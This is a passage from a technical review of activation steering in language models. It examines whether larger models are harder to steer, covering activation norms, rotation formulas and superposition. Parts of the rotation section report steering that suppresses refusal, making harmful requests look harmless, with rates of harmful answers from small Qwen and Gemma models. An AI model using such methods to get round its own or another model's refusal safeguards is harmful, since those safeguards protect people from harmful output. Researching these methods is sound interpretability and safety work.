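Task vectors provide some further evidence that larger models are easier to steer. A task vector is an activation recorded from a prompt with worked examples, such as pairs of countries and capitals. The researcher substitutes it for the activation in a prompt without examples and checks whether the model still performs the task. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) found in *Steering off Course* that this worked decently in all seven models they tested with at least 13 billion parameters, and that results were less stable in smaller ones. Because the vector replaces the activation outright, there is no steering strength to miscalibrate. But across models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, they found no pattern in number of layers, width or the other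 architectural properties they examined that explained which models resisted steering.

### Effect and damage measured together

Two further studies measure damage as well as effect, and in both, the smaller models did better. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) used steering to generate examples of bad answers, such as toxic or sycophantic ones, for training safety classifiers. The study steered OLMo-2 at 7B and 32B towards four such behaviours with four kinds of steering vector, and tried ten strengths for each of the 16 combinations. One language model rated how clearly the answers showed the behaviour, a second rated their coherence, and a third score measured the variety of their vocabulary. The study combined the three scores using their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low.

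By this combined measure, the 7B model was significantly better in eight combinations and the 32B model in two, with no significant difference in the other six. The 7B model also had a higher average score for the behaviour alone. Deshpande and colleagues rightly restrict the conclusion to OLMo-2, since they tested one family at two sizes.

A more basic difficulty is that both models were steered at the same ten strengths, with no adjustment for activation norm, and the scores are averages over all ten. If a model needs stronger steering, more of those strengths fall below its usable range, which lowers its average even if its best setting is just as good. The number of layers also matters because the main experiment steered every layer. In a side experiment on the 7B model, steering one layer at a strength of 9 produced about as useful a training set as steering all layers at 0.7. The 32B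 model has 64 layers and the 7B model has 32, so at equal strengths the larger model was steered at twice as many layers, and the size of each intervention relative to the model's activations is unknown.

The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an informal test on Gemma 3 that comes closer to measuring the usable range. The AI model Claude took the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara, which is a falcon. Claude then steered Gemma 3 models of several sizes with this vector at a range of strengths, asked each what type of bird a caracara is, and counted the answers that contained the word "owl". It measured damage with five simple Python problems. The range of strengths that produced the false answer without ruining the code was narrower in larger models. As the strength increased, the largest models became incoherent before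 they gave the false answer.

That last result does not depend on the units of strength, because it concerns only whether the false answer appears before the collapse within a single model, whatever the norm of its activations. But the width of the usable range is hard to compare between models in raw units.

But the evidence is thin. The author tested only two more questions, one about Australia's capital and one about a planet, and only on the three smallest models, though the range also narrowed with size on these questions. Five coding problems give a very coarse measure of damage, and counting the word "owl" would also credit an answer that denies the bird is an owl. Each vector came from a single pair of words.

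The choice of behaviour may matter most, since a larger model has probably learned more firmly what a caracara is and is therefore harder to steer towards a false answer. In the comments, the author attributes most of the result to this, suggesting that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, but acknowledges that better steering methods might have worked. A fairer test would use facts that the models state with equal confidence before steering. The original test is also weak evidence about steering a model's tone or willingness to refuse, which doesn't require overriding a correct answer. Still, AE Studio's *Endogenous Steering Resistance* reports, from a small sample, that larger Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models more often return to their task while the steering continues.

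Most of these results are consistent with larger models reacting less to an intervention of a given strength. Their behaviour would change less, as in Llama 2 and OLMo-2, and their text would stay coherent under stronger edits, as in the rotation experiments on Qwen2.5. Larger models would then need stronger interventions, but steering would work no worse at those strengths. The Gemma 3 test doesn't fit this explanation, because the largest models never gave the false answer while still coherent, however strong the intervention. If the same is true of behaviours other than false facts, larger models are harder to steer in a way that stronger interventions can't fix.

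### Seventeen models and relative strength

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* is the most thorough attempt to compare models fairly. Wu, Zhao and Chen tested 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, steering them towards concepts such as Paris, Einstein and the dolphin. For each concept, they computed a difference-in-means vector between sentences about the concept and neutral sentences, then added it to the model's activations as it processed neutral prompts.

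The first experiment used common shortcuts. It added the raw vector with one raw coefficient at a fixed layer and measured the probability of the concept's first token. Across five Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, the effect rose steadily with size, which could be mistaken for evidence that steerability emerges in larger models.

The raw vectors, however, were not equally strong pushes. Their length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation norm, moving up and down across the five models with no consistent relation to size. For an activation perpendicular to the vector, these fractions correspond to turns of

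$$\arctan(0.12) \approx 6.8^\circ \qquad \text{and} \qquad \arctan(0.27) \approx 15.1^\circ.$$

The same recipe therefore turned activations more than twice as far in one model as in another, which is a large difference in practice. When Wu and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards Paris at a relative strength of 0.2, a turn of about 11 degrees, the model wrote a fluent story with the Eiffel Tower in it. At 0.35, or about 19 degrees, it repeated "Parisian" over and over.

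The mismatch between families can be much worse. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) computed steering vectors for three models of similar width. The vectors' lengths peaked above 10,000 in Gemma-3 and near 1,150 in Qwen-3, and stayed below 25 in Llama-3.2. The paper suggests that the larger vectors partly explain why Gemma-3 responded so well to steering. Comparing models that are each steered with their own raw vector cannot separate the effect of vector length from any effect of model size.

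Wu's team then replaced the shortcuts, setting each push as a fraction of the activation norm. They measured how far the push raised the log-probability of the concept's words relative to those of a matched concept, such as Tokyo for Paris, instead of using one token's probability. They also stopped fixing the layer and strength by hand, and instead tried 15 settings (three layers at five strengths) for each model on part of a set of 24 concepts. They picked the best setting and scored it on concepts not used to choose it, so that a lucky setting wouldn't inflate the result.

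The success rates depended heavily on the choice of setting. The team counted a concept as a success if its own vector made its words more likely, the matched concept's vector made them less likely, and random vectors did neither. At a hand-picked setting two thirds of the way through the network, the success rates from the smallest Qwen3 model to the 14B one were 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%, which could be mistaken for a decline with size. With held-out selection, they were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%. All five models did best at about 80% of their depth, so the hand-picked layer was too early for all of them.

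The table shows the average effects in log-probability. An asterisk marks models of 24B and above, for which the team searched fewer settings.

| Family | Steering effect by model size |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 9.4; 1.7B: 17.2; 4B: 6.9; 8B: 13.2; 14B: 13.1; 32B: 4.9* |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B: 7.1* |
| Llama 3 | 1B: 11.0; 3B: 13.1; 8B: 11.0; 70B: 4.5* |
| Phi | 3.8B: 29.4; 14B: 17.8 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B: 21.0; 27B: 22.9* |
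| Mistral | 8B: 7.0; 24B: 5.5* |

Steering had a significant positive effect in every model. Across the five Qwen3 models up to 14B, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of the parameter count (95% interval −0.11 to +0.73). Because the interval includes zero, Wu and colleagues report no detectable trend, but they caution that steerability may still depend on size.

The caution is justified because the experiment cannot rule out that the effect grows by 3.3 between 0.6B and 14B, more than a quarter of the five-model average of 12.0. The effect would grow by that much at the top of the interval, since the range covers about 4.5 doublings.

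The true uncertainty is also larger than the interval suggests. The team calculated the interval by resampling concepts within the same five models, so it reflects how the slope might change with other concepts but not with other models. The Qwen3 models come from separate training runs, and their effects rise from 9.4 to 17.2 and then fall to 6.9 within the first three sizes. An ordinary regression that treats each model as one observation gives almost the same slope, 0.30, but a 95% interval from about −3.7 to +4.3, so these five models provide very little evidence about the effect of size.

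Adding a single model, Qwen3-32B, reverses the sign of the slope, which becomes about −0.7 per doubling. In four of the five families with more than one size, the largest model has a smaller effect than the smallest, but these comparisons don't clearly show that larger models resist steering. In three of the four, the largest model had a coarser search, which could have missed its best strength. The fourth family is Phi, where the two models belong to different generations and only the smaller one has had instruction tuning. Models of similar size differ just as much, with an effect of 29.4 in the 3.8B Phi model and 6.9 in the 4B Qwen3 model.

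The paper's explanation of the original upward trend is less secure than its criticism of raw units. It attributes the trend to a combination of raw units, the choice of measure and the fixed setting, and says that correcting any one of them removes it. The evidence is a smaller experiment that tested raw and relative strength, each with fixed and held-out settings, using the improved measure throughout. None of the four slopes was still significantly different from zero, but they did not clearly shrink. With raw units and a fixed setting, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62, which only just includes zero. With relative strength and held-out settings, it was +0.31, with a much wider interval from −2.87 to +4.05.

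This experiment measured the effect of steering but not how well the models tolerated it. The team scored log-probabilities on short prompts and did not systematically test whether each model could still write. Relative strengths in the main search ranged from 0.25 to 4, all above the 0.2 at which Llama-3.1-8B wrote its fluent story. Some of the winning settings may therefore be too strong for the model to generate coherent text. A 0.6B model and a 14B model could show the same effect in the table even if only one of them remained usable.

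### How to compare models of different sizes

A fair comparison requires models of several sizes from one family, all at the same stage of training. It also requires several behaviours, because some respond to steering much better than others. In Qwen3-8B, Wu's team measured an average effect of 20.4 for objects and 7.5 for abstract ideas. Once the models and behaviours are chosen, the procedure has five steps.

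1. Set the push as a fraction of the activation norm. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* does this separately for every token, which matters because norms also vary within one model, and sweeps the fraction from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Finer steps are advisable at the lower end, given that Llama-3.1-8B went from fluent text to pure repetition between 0.2 and 0.35. If a single average norm has to serve for all tokens, it should come from the same kind of token as the steering vector. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a mismatch of this sort, in which the vector came from the last real token of each prompt but the average norm also covered padding, the filler tokens that bring prompts to equal length. The size of such a push can depend on how much padding the prompts happened to need.

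2. Choose the layer separately for each model, on prompts or concepts that the final test does not use. The middle layer is a common default, but in Billa's test of turning answers about London into answers about Paris, it had no effect in either Gemma-2-2B or OLMo-2-1B, while a later layer worked in both. Default settings can make a steerable model look unsteerable. For function vectors, which add a summary of worked examples to the activation, Da Silva and colleagues regained at least 90% of the accuracy that five real examples give in only 20% of combinations of model and task. When they also searched over the vector's strength and the number of attention heads that contributed to it, the share rose to 52%.

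3. Repeat the test with random vectors and with vectors for unrelated behaviours, at the same layer and of the same length. If these move the measure as much as the real vector does, the supposed steering effect is just a disturbance. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) ran such a control on a vector for a word task. In a Llama model the right vector had a normalized effect of 0.82, while four others of equal length ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. The paper found that this selectivity depends on the model. It also found that unrelated vectors begin to affect the answer at late layers, which is a reason to run the control at the chosen layer and not at a convenient one.

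4. Measure the full curves for effect and damage on the same generated answers. In several real models, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same S-shaped rise in concept probability as in their simplified one. Near the steep middle of that curve, a small difference in sensitivity between two models looks like a large difference in steerability, while near either end it disappears. The damage curve is just as necessary. In Qwen2.5-7B, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that stronger steering kept improving the score for the intended concept after the model had begun to ignore its instructions and lose fluency.

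5. Compare the models at equal damage. Two numbers per model are enough: the relative strength at which coherence falls to some limit, such as 90% of answers, and the share of answers that show the behaviour at that strength or below. The first measures tolerance, and the second measures how well steering can work in that model at an acceptable cost.

The last step is necessary because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, interventions of equal relative strength may not disturb models equally. Small models that reach the coherence limit at a lower strength are harder to steer only if they also show the behaviour less often at that limit than larger models do at theirs. Otherwise, they just need a weaker intervention.

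Wu and colleagues estimate that a study that could rule out a slope of +0.3 per doubling would need three to four times as many concepts or models as they used. Adding models would be more useful, because more concepts would only describe the same five Qwen3 checkpoints more precisely.

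## Activation norms and the size of the push

Activation norms vary between models, and within each model they vary by layer and by token. Measurements show only a slight link between model size and the spread of norms. If norms varied more within small models, the same coefficient would push more of their activations too far, and that alone could make small models look fragile. Dang and Ngo argue instead that Vu and Nguyen's rotation breaks small models because it changes the length of their activations, but this argument rests on an error in a proof.

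### Why norms grow with depth

Suppose every block adds a vector of norm $a$ to the residual stream and all these vectors are perpendicular. By Pythagoras, their sum after $n$ blocks has norm $a\sqrt{n}$, so it doubles between the 10th block and the 40th. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this calculation to justify dividing the stream by $\sqrt{n}$, which keeps its norm roughly constant with depth. The uncorrected norm grows even faster if the blocks' outputs partly align with the stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) concludes that the norm tends to grow unless the outputs systematically point against the stream.

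In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found that the residual stream norm grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41 of the 48-layer GPT2-XL. Over 36 layers that compounds to a factor of $1.045^{36} \approx 4.9$, far more than uncorrelated outputs of the observed size would produce. This is partly because the attention weights that write to the stream grow at about the same rate. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that training may produce this growth because a block can't subtract an old feature exactly, but can reduce its relative size by writing slightly larger new ones. Exact subtraction would require knowing the activation's scale, and the block receives only the normalized activation.

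Activation norms usually grow across layers, but unevenly. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) found that the average norm over 10 million tokens rises across layers. Dang and Ngo found that the norm in Qwen2.5-7B grows rapidly in the early layers, plateaus in the middle and rises steeply near the output. Heimersheim and Turner saw the norm fall in some EleutherAI models and grow faster than exponentially in the very small GPT-2 models. Using one coefficient for all layers of those GPT-2 models would make the push especially uneven relative to the norm, but a couple of old models from one family are too few to establish a rule about model size.

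Activation norms grow across layers, so a push also becomes smaller relative to the activation after the edit. If a push at layer 5 of GPT2-XL starts at half the activation's length and later layers neither amplify nor cancel it, it is about a tenth of the activation's length by layer 41.

### Very large activations on a first token

Activation norms can differ far more between tokens than between layers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) documents activations in which a few entries are enormous. These occur in both small and large models, from the 2.7B Phi-2 to 70B Llama models, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Falcon.

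The affected token is often the first in the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the effect mainly to the MLP of one layer, which amplifies that token to hundreds or thousands of times the level of the others. But the position varies. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B the first full stop carries the massive activation, unless a beginning-of-sequence marker precedes the text and carries it instead. In Llama 2 70B, Sun and colleagues found massive activations on number tokens such as "0" and "2".

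A model can hold very large activations because each block normalizes its input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a large magnitude as having almost no downside when the model runs, though it affects the gradients during training.

For steering, these tokens cause trouble in two ways. A push of ordinary size has practically no effect on them, and they distort any average norm that includes them. Take a 100-token prompt in which 99 tokens have a norm of 50 and the first has a norm of 25,000. The average is

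$$\frac{99 \times 50 + 25{,}000}{100} \approx 300.$$

A researcher who aims for a relative strength of 0.1 and uses this average will add a vector of length 30. For the 99 ordinary tokens, that is a relative strength of 0.6. Using the median would avoid the error in this example, and so would leaving the first token out of the average, but in Mistral-7B the researcher would have to check where the massive activation occurs.

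### One coefficient, many doses

Even without massive activations, a fixed coefficient produces a different relative change in activations with different norms. The table shows the effect of adding a push of length 10 to three activations perpendicular to it.

| Activation norm | Relative strength $c$ | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 26.6° |
| 50 | 0.2 | 11.3° |
| 200 | 0.05 | 2.9° |

In the experiment with the Paris vector, Llama-3.1-8B wrote fluently at 0.2 and repeated one word at 0.35. If a model with similar limits received the three doses above at three different layers, one dose would be well past the point of collapse and another would have little effect, but neither problem would be visible from their average of 0.25.

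Variation in activation norms within one layer would also change the dose. If the coefficient were set from the average norm to give a dose of 0.2, an activation with a norm 43% below that average would receive a dose of 0.35.

### Norm spread and model size

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) measured the spread of norms in seven models as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The values below are averages over layers. All the models are instruction-tuned except the one marked as base.

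| Model | Width $d$ | Norm spread |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 2,304 | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 3.1% |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 3.2% |
| Llama 8B (base) | 4,096 | 2.5% |
| Gemma 27B | 4,608 | 2.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 5,120 | 2.3% |
| Llama 70B | 8,192 | 2.5% |

The smallest model does have the widest spread, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this. The squared length of an activation is a sum of $d$ squared entries. If the entries vary independently, their fluctuations cancel more completely when there are more of them. For normally distributed entries with mean zero, the relative spread of the length is about

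$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}},$$

or 1.5% at the width of Gemma 2B and 0.8% at that of Llama 70B. The measured spreads are two to three times larger, but they shrink with width at about the predicted rate. Guda fitted an exponent of −0.50, with an uncertainty of 0.18, after leaving out the base model and the 70B model, which ran at reduced numerical precision.

This trend is much too weak to explain why small models collapse. At an intended strength of 0.2, doses within one standard deviation range from 0.193 to 0.207 in Gemma 2B and from 0.195 to 0.205 in Llama 70B. The two versions of Llama 8B differ more from each other than most of the larger models do.

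Guda used only 40 prompts, many of them rewordings of the same short questions, which probably makes the norms look more uniform than they are in ordinary use. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) used 5,918 question-and-answer pairs and found wider spreads. From the fourth layer onwards, the spread did not exceed 14.6% in any of eight models. The paper describes some layers of Gemma-2-2B and GPT-OSS-20B as more dispersed, but not those of the smaller Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Even with a spread of 14.6%, if the intended dose is 0.2, the actual dose is between about 0.17 and 0.23 for activations within one standard deviation of the mean.

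The spread of activation norms seems to depend more on model family than on size. Among the seven models Aparin and Gaintseva studied, the norms of the Llama and Qwen models were fairly concentrated in the middle and later layers, while those of Gemma-2-9B varied much more in most layers. Gemma-2-9B was not the smallest model, since the seven included a 1B Llama and a 3B Qwen. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma's additional normalization after each block causes the wider spread.

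All these figures come from the last token of each prompt. A push applied at every token is also affected by how activation norms vary within a text, which is probably more than they vary between the last tokens of different prompts. Whether the variation within a text depends on model size is an open question.

Differences in activation length can make a fixed coefficient too large for some tokens in activation addition. They could not account for the rotation experiments, though, which provide most of the evidence that small models collapse sooner. If an activation doubles in length without changing direction, its component in the steering plane also doubles, so a rotation moves it twice as far and the move stays the same relative to its length. Vu and Nguyen also apply the rotation after the normalization layer, which removes most of the differences in length.

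A high norm might still reduce tolerance when the intervention is scaled to it. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) added noise in proportion to the norm and found the Pythia and StarCoder families less robust than OpenLLaMA, whose first-layer norms were the lowest. The paper attributes this to the larger absolute noise. Absolute size alone should not matter after normalization, but noise scaled to a large early activation may stay large relative to what later layers add. The families were trained differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

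### The claim that rotation changes the norm

Dang and Ngo argue that the formula in *Angular Steering* does not preserve norms, that the distorted activations fall outside the range a model normally processes, and that small models have less capacity to absorb the distortion. The formula replaces $p$, the part of the activation in the steering plane, with $\|p\|\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2)$. A small example is enough to test the claim. Let $h = (3, 4, 12)$ and let the plane consist of the first two coordinates, with $b_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $b_2 = (0,1,0)$. Then $p = (3,4,0)$, which has length 5. At $\theta = 0$ the formula gives

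$$h' = (0,0,12) + 5\,(1,0,0) = (5,0,12).$$

The original norm is $\sqrt{9+16+144} = 13$, and the new one is $\sqrt{25+144} = 13$. The vector has changed but its length has not.

The same holds for every activation and every angle. The part outside the plane, $h-p$, stays as it was. The new part lies in the plane, so it is perpendicular to $h-p$, and it has length $\|p\|$ because $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$. Therefore

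$$\|h'\|^2 = \|h-p\|^2 + \|p\|^2 = \|h\|^2.$$

The published proof also starts from $\theta = 0$, on the assumption that this should leave the activation unchanged. It correctly shows that $h'$ equals $h$ only if $p$ already points along $b_1$. But its conclusion that the norms must differ in all other cases does not follow, since $(3,4,12)$ and $(5,0,12)$ are different vectors with the same norm. The assumption about $\theta = 0$ is also wrong, because $\theta$ in this formula is the activation's final angle, so setting it to 0 turns the activation to face $b_1$.

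The released code could still differ from the printed equation. For example, the norm would change if the code's two axes were not exactly perpendicular or not of length 1. The error would directly affect the model's computations, because the edit comes after normalization and nothing rescales the vector before the block uses it. Comparing norms before and after the edit would show whether the code preserves them. Until someone reports such a measurement, the collapse of small models under this rotation needs another explanation.

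Changing the norm can also help, as Aparin and Gaintseva showed directly. They rotated activations until their cosine similarity with the steering vector reached a chosen value, then multiplied their norm by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. At the strongest setting, a cosine of 0.7, the 1.2 multiplier gave the lowest perplexity in every test. Increasing the norm reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and hardly changed the steering effect. Since 1.2 was the largest multiplier tested, the best value may be higher.

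The paper suggests that a longer activation leaves more room for information other than the steered concept, which is consistent with the geometry. If an activation starts out perpendicular to the steering vector, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 at constant length shrinks everything else in it to $\sqrt{1-0.7^2} \approx 71\%$ of its original size. Lengthening the result by 20% restores that to about 86%, while activation addition would leave it unchanged. Strict norm preservation therefore weakens the rest of the activation at high strengths.

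### Rotating to an angle and rotating by an angle

The formula that Dang and Ngo prefer turns every activation *by* the same angle, instead of *to* the same angle like the one they criticize. This difference is unrelated to length.

If a second token is $(-3, 4, 12)$, rotating both it and the first token, $(3, 4, 12)$, *to* angle zero gives $(5,0,12)$ for each. The original vectors can't be recovered from this result, because rotating to an angle keeps the length of the in-plane part but erases its direction. Rotating *by* 90 degrees instead turns the first token into $(-4,3,12)$ and the second into $(-4,-3,12)$. These are as far apart as the originals, and rotating them back by 90 degrees recovers the original vectors.

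The erased information matters for refusal because Vu and Nguyen found that activations for harmful and harmless requests point in opposite ways along the refusal direction. Rotating both to a fixed angle gives them the same orientation in the plane. Rotating them by 180 degrees instead swaps them, which should make harmful requests look harmless to later computations but may also make harmless ones look harmful. If other features have components in the same plane, rotating to a fixed angle also reduces how much those components differ between tokens. This could be one reason it does so much damage, although neither paper tests the idea.

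Dang and Ngo compared the formulas in three models, using the same selected layers and the same angle. They used a classifier to judge whether answers to harmful requests were harmful, and a text search to count refusal phrases. In another experiment, they rotated activations *by* the same angle at every layer. Each cell gives the share of harmful answers, then the share of answers with a refusal phrase.

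| Model | Rotation *to*, selected layers | Rotation *by*, selected layers | Rotation *by*, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3% / 98% | 74% / 0% | 31% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% / 98% | 85% / 0% | 55% / 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% / 97% | 68% / 0% | 28% / 0% |

The paper presents the gap between the first two columns as proof that norm preservation is essential. But the two formulas use the angle setting differently. At a setting of 200 degrees, an activation that starts at 60 degrees ends at 200 under one formula and at 260 under the other. The team chose the angle that worked best for its own method, and the same setting may work poorly for the older one. A fair test would search for the best angle separately for each formula.

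The results also contradict the proposed mechanism. Under the older formula, the models kept refusing almost as they did without steering. Their text should have broken down if the formula distorted activations enough to make small models collapse. Broken text can contain refusal phrases, but results from a second classifier, PolyGuard, make that explanation unlikely here. The researchers found that PolyGuard tends to label repetitive or garbled text as unsafe, yet it flagged no more than 8% of the answers under the older formula.

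Rotating *by* the angle at every layer produced the opposite pattern. PolyGuard flagged at least 98% of answers in all three models, while the main classifier judged only 28% to 55% harmful. Dang and Ngo attribute this gap to degraded text. They correctly prove that the formula in that experiment preserves norms, but it apparently still damaged the output. The older formula did not cause this damage when they applied it only to the selected layers. The choice of layers explains both outcomes better than the norm does, although the comparison lacks direct measures of coherence.

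### Natural activations

An activation can have the correct norm and still be unnatural, meaning the model could not plausibly have produced it. Only a tiny fraction of vectors of length 13 even roughly resemble real activations.

In an experiment by Guda, disrupting the structure of activations changed models' predictions far more than reducing their length. The experiment set aside the few directions most closely tied to the next prediction and edited the rest, more than 99% of the dimensions, at one early layer of ten models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Halving the length of this remainder barely changed the models' next-token probabilities, with an average divergence of 0.047. Shuffling its entries and randomly flipping their signs kept its length the same but produced a divergence of 2.846, about 60 times as much.

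Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, tried to restore that structure after steering. They trained a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. During training, they mixed each real activation $z$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,\epsilon,$$

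and the network learned to predict the difference between the noise and the activation. It can then remove noise step by step. To correct a steered activation, the researchers rescale it, mix it half and half with noise ($t = 0.5$), and let the network remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise blurs the fine detail, and the network fills in detail typical of real activations, ideally without losing the meaning that steering added.

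The correction does little harm by itself. It raised the prediction loss by 0.05 when applied to unsteered activations in an 8B Llama base model. Reconstructing the same activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into candidate features, raised the loss by 0.20.

At equal fluency, steered answers generally expressed the intended concept more strongly with the correction than without it. The team steered the 8B base model with 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder and the instruction-tuned version with vectors for three personality traits, and a judge model scored the answers for both concept and fluency. For an "evil" persona, a coefficient of 3.0 with the correction gave the same fluency as 2.0 without it, but that fluency was poor, at only 34 out of 100.

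The researchers steered sentiment in a 1B Llama model and varied the diffusion model from 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters. More training compute improved both the diffusion model's fit to real activations and the steering results. The diffusion model's correction helped most when the push was at least as long as the average activation.

These results support the view that steering damages text partly by producing activations unlike any the model normally encounters. They do not isolate the effect of the norm, because the correction can change both an activation's length and its direction. The diffusion model also processes each token separately, so a corrected activation may be typical in general but wrong for its sentence. Luo and colleagues tested the 1B and 8B models on different tasks and did not measure whether an equal relative push takes the smaller model's activations further from their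 natural range.

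## Superposition and interference between features

Vu and Nguyen suspect that small models collapse because they pack their features too tightly. A narrow model has fewer dimensions to keep features apart, so a push along one feature should disturb the others more. How quickly this disturbance shrinks with width follows from geometry if the number of features active at once stays the same. If larger models activate more features at once, they lose some or all of their advantage.

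### Five features in two dimensions

A $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. They showed that the network can still store more than $d$ features if each one is rarely present.

Superposition is the storing of more features than there are dimensions. In one example, a network had to fit five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

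Superposition makes features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also produces a reading of $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$ along each neighbour, even when those features are absent. The network's last step subtracts a small amount from each reading and sets negative results to zero, which can remove a false reading of this size. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present, its false reading doubles to 0.62, which is harder to tell from a real one. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once.

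The number of *almost* perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension $d$. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that a model can represent and access exponentially many features if only a few are active at a time.

Superposition density is the number of features a model represents per dimension of its width. In the pentagon it is 2.5. In a language model it depends on what counts as represented. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) count only features whose values a given type of decoder can recover to a set accuracy. In their example, two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while a purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The density can therefore be 2 when measured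 with the first decoder and lower with the second.

### How much a push disturbs other features

Take two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions and choose coordinates so that the first vector lies along the first axis. Their overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) is then the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ entries sum to 1, and no entry is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The typical overlap is therefore

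$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

Now suppose that an activation is the sum of $k$ active features, each with strength $a$ and nearly perpendicular to the others. By Pythagoras, its norm is about $a\sqrt k$, so a push of relative strength $c$ has length $c\,a\sqrt k$. The push changes the reading of another feature by its own length times the overlap. As a fraction of that feature's strength, the change is typically

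$$\frac{1}{a}\cdot c\,a\sqrt{k}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d} = c\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}.$$

With 100 active features, a push of size $c$ would change each one by a fraction $0.33c$ of its strength at a width of 896, and $0.17c$ at a width of 3,584. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) lists these as the widths of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. For $c = 0.2$, the change would be about 7% in the smaller model and 3% in the larger one.

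The calculation assumes that the features are equally strong, point in directions unrelated to the steering vector, and make up the whole activation. It also covers only one push at one layer, before later layers respond. A feature at a tenth of the usual strength would undergo ten times the relative disturbance. If all activations share a large component, a push scaled to their norm is larger relative to the features.

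The push also gives false readings for absent features. Among a million of them, the largest overlap with the push would be about five times the typical one. At $c = 0.2$, the largest false reading would be about a third of a real feature's strength in the 0.5B model and a sixth in the 7B model.

Even so, this interference seems too weak to explain a sudden collapse. The active features already interfere with one another before anyone steers the model. A formula in *Emergent Phases of Superposition* by Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) implies that this natural noise has a typical size of $\sqrt{k/d}$ for equally strong features with random overlaps. The push adds noise $c$ times as large. Independent noise adds by Pythagoras, so the total grows by a factor of

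$$\sqrt{1+c^2},$$

which is 2% at $c = 0.2$ and 6% at $c = 0.35$, whatever the width. Yet between those two strengths, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed into repeating "Parisian".

Steering changes the intended feature far more than it changes unrelated ones. With $k$ features active, the push raises the intended feature by $c\sqrt k$ times the strength of a normal active feature. If $k = 100$, that is 2 times at $c = 0.2$ and 3.5 times at $c = 0.35$. Repeating "Parisian" looks more like an excess of the intended feature than a disturbance of unrelated ones.

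Interference could still matter if real features are not arranged at random. Training can keep features that often occur together nearly perpendicular, which would make the natural noise lower than the formula suggests. A steering vector is added after training, so it has not been kept nearly perpendicular to the features active alongside it. The vector is also usually the same at every token, so its errors can't cancel out over a passage as random noise might.

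### Whether larger models activate more features

The advantage of width depends on $k$. Suppose a model represents $\rho$ features per dimension and each is active with probability $p$. Then $k = p\rho d$, and the disturbance becomes

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}} = c\,\sqrt{p\rho}.$$

Width cancels out, so a larger model is less exposed to interference only if it has a lower superposition density or its features are active less often. The table compares widths 896 and 3,584, assuming the narrower model has 100 active features and a disturbance of $0.33c$.

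| Growth of $k$ | Active features at width 3,584 | Disturbance at width 3,584 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | $0.17c$ |
| In proportion to $\sqrt d$ | 200 | $0.24c$ |
| In proportion to $d$ | 400 | $0.33c$ |
| In proportion to $d^2$ | 1,600 | $0.67c$ |

A larger model probably also represents finer distinctions in a text than a smaller one does, such as the dialect of a speaker or the legal status of a contract. Some of these will be active too, so $k$ is probably higher in the larger model.

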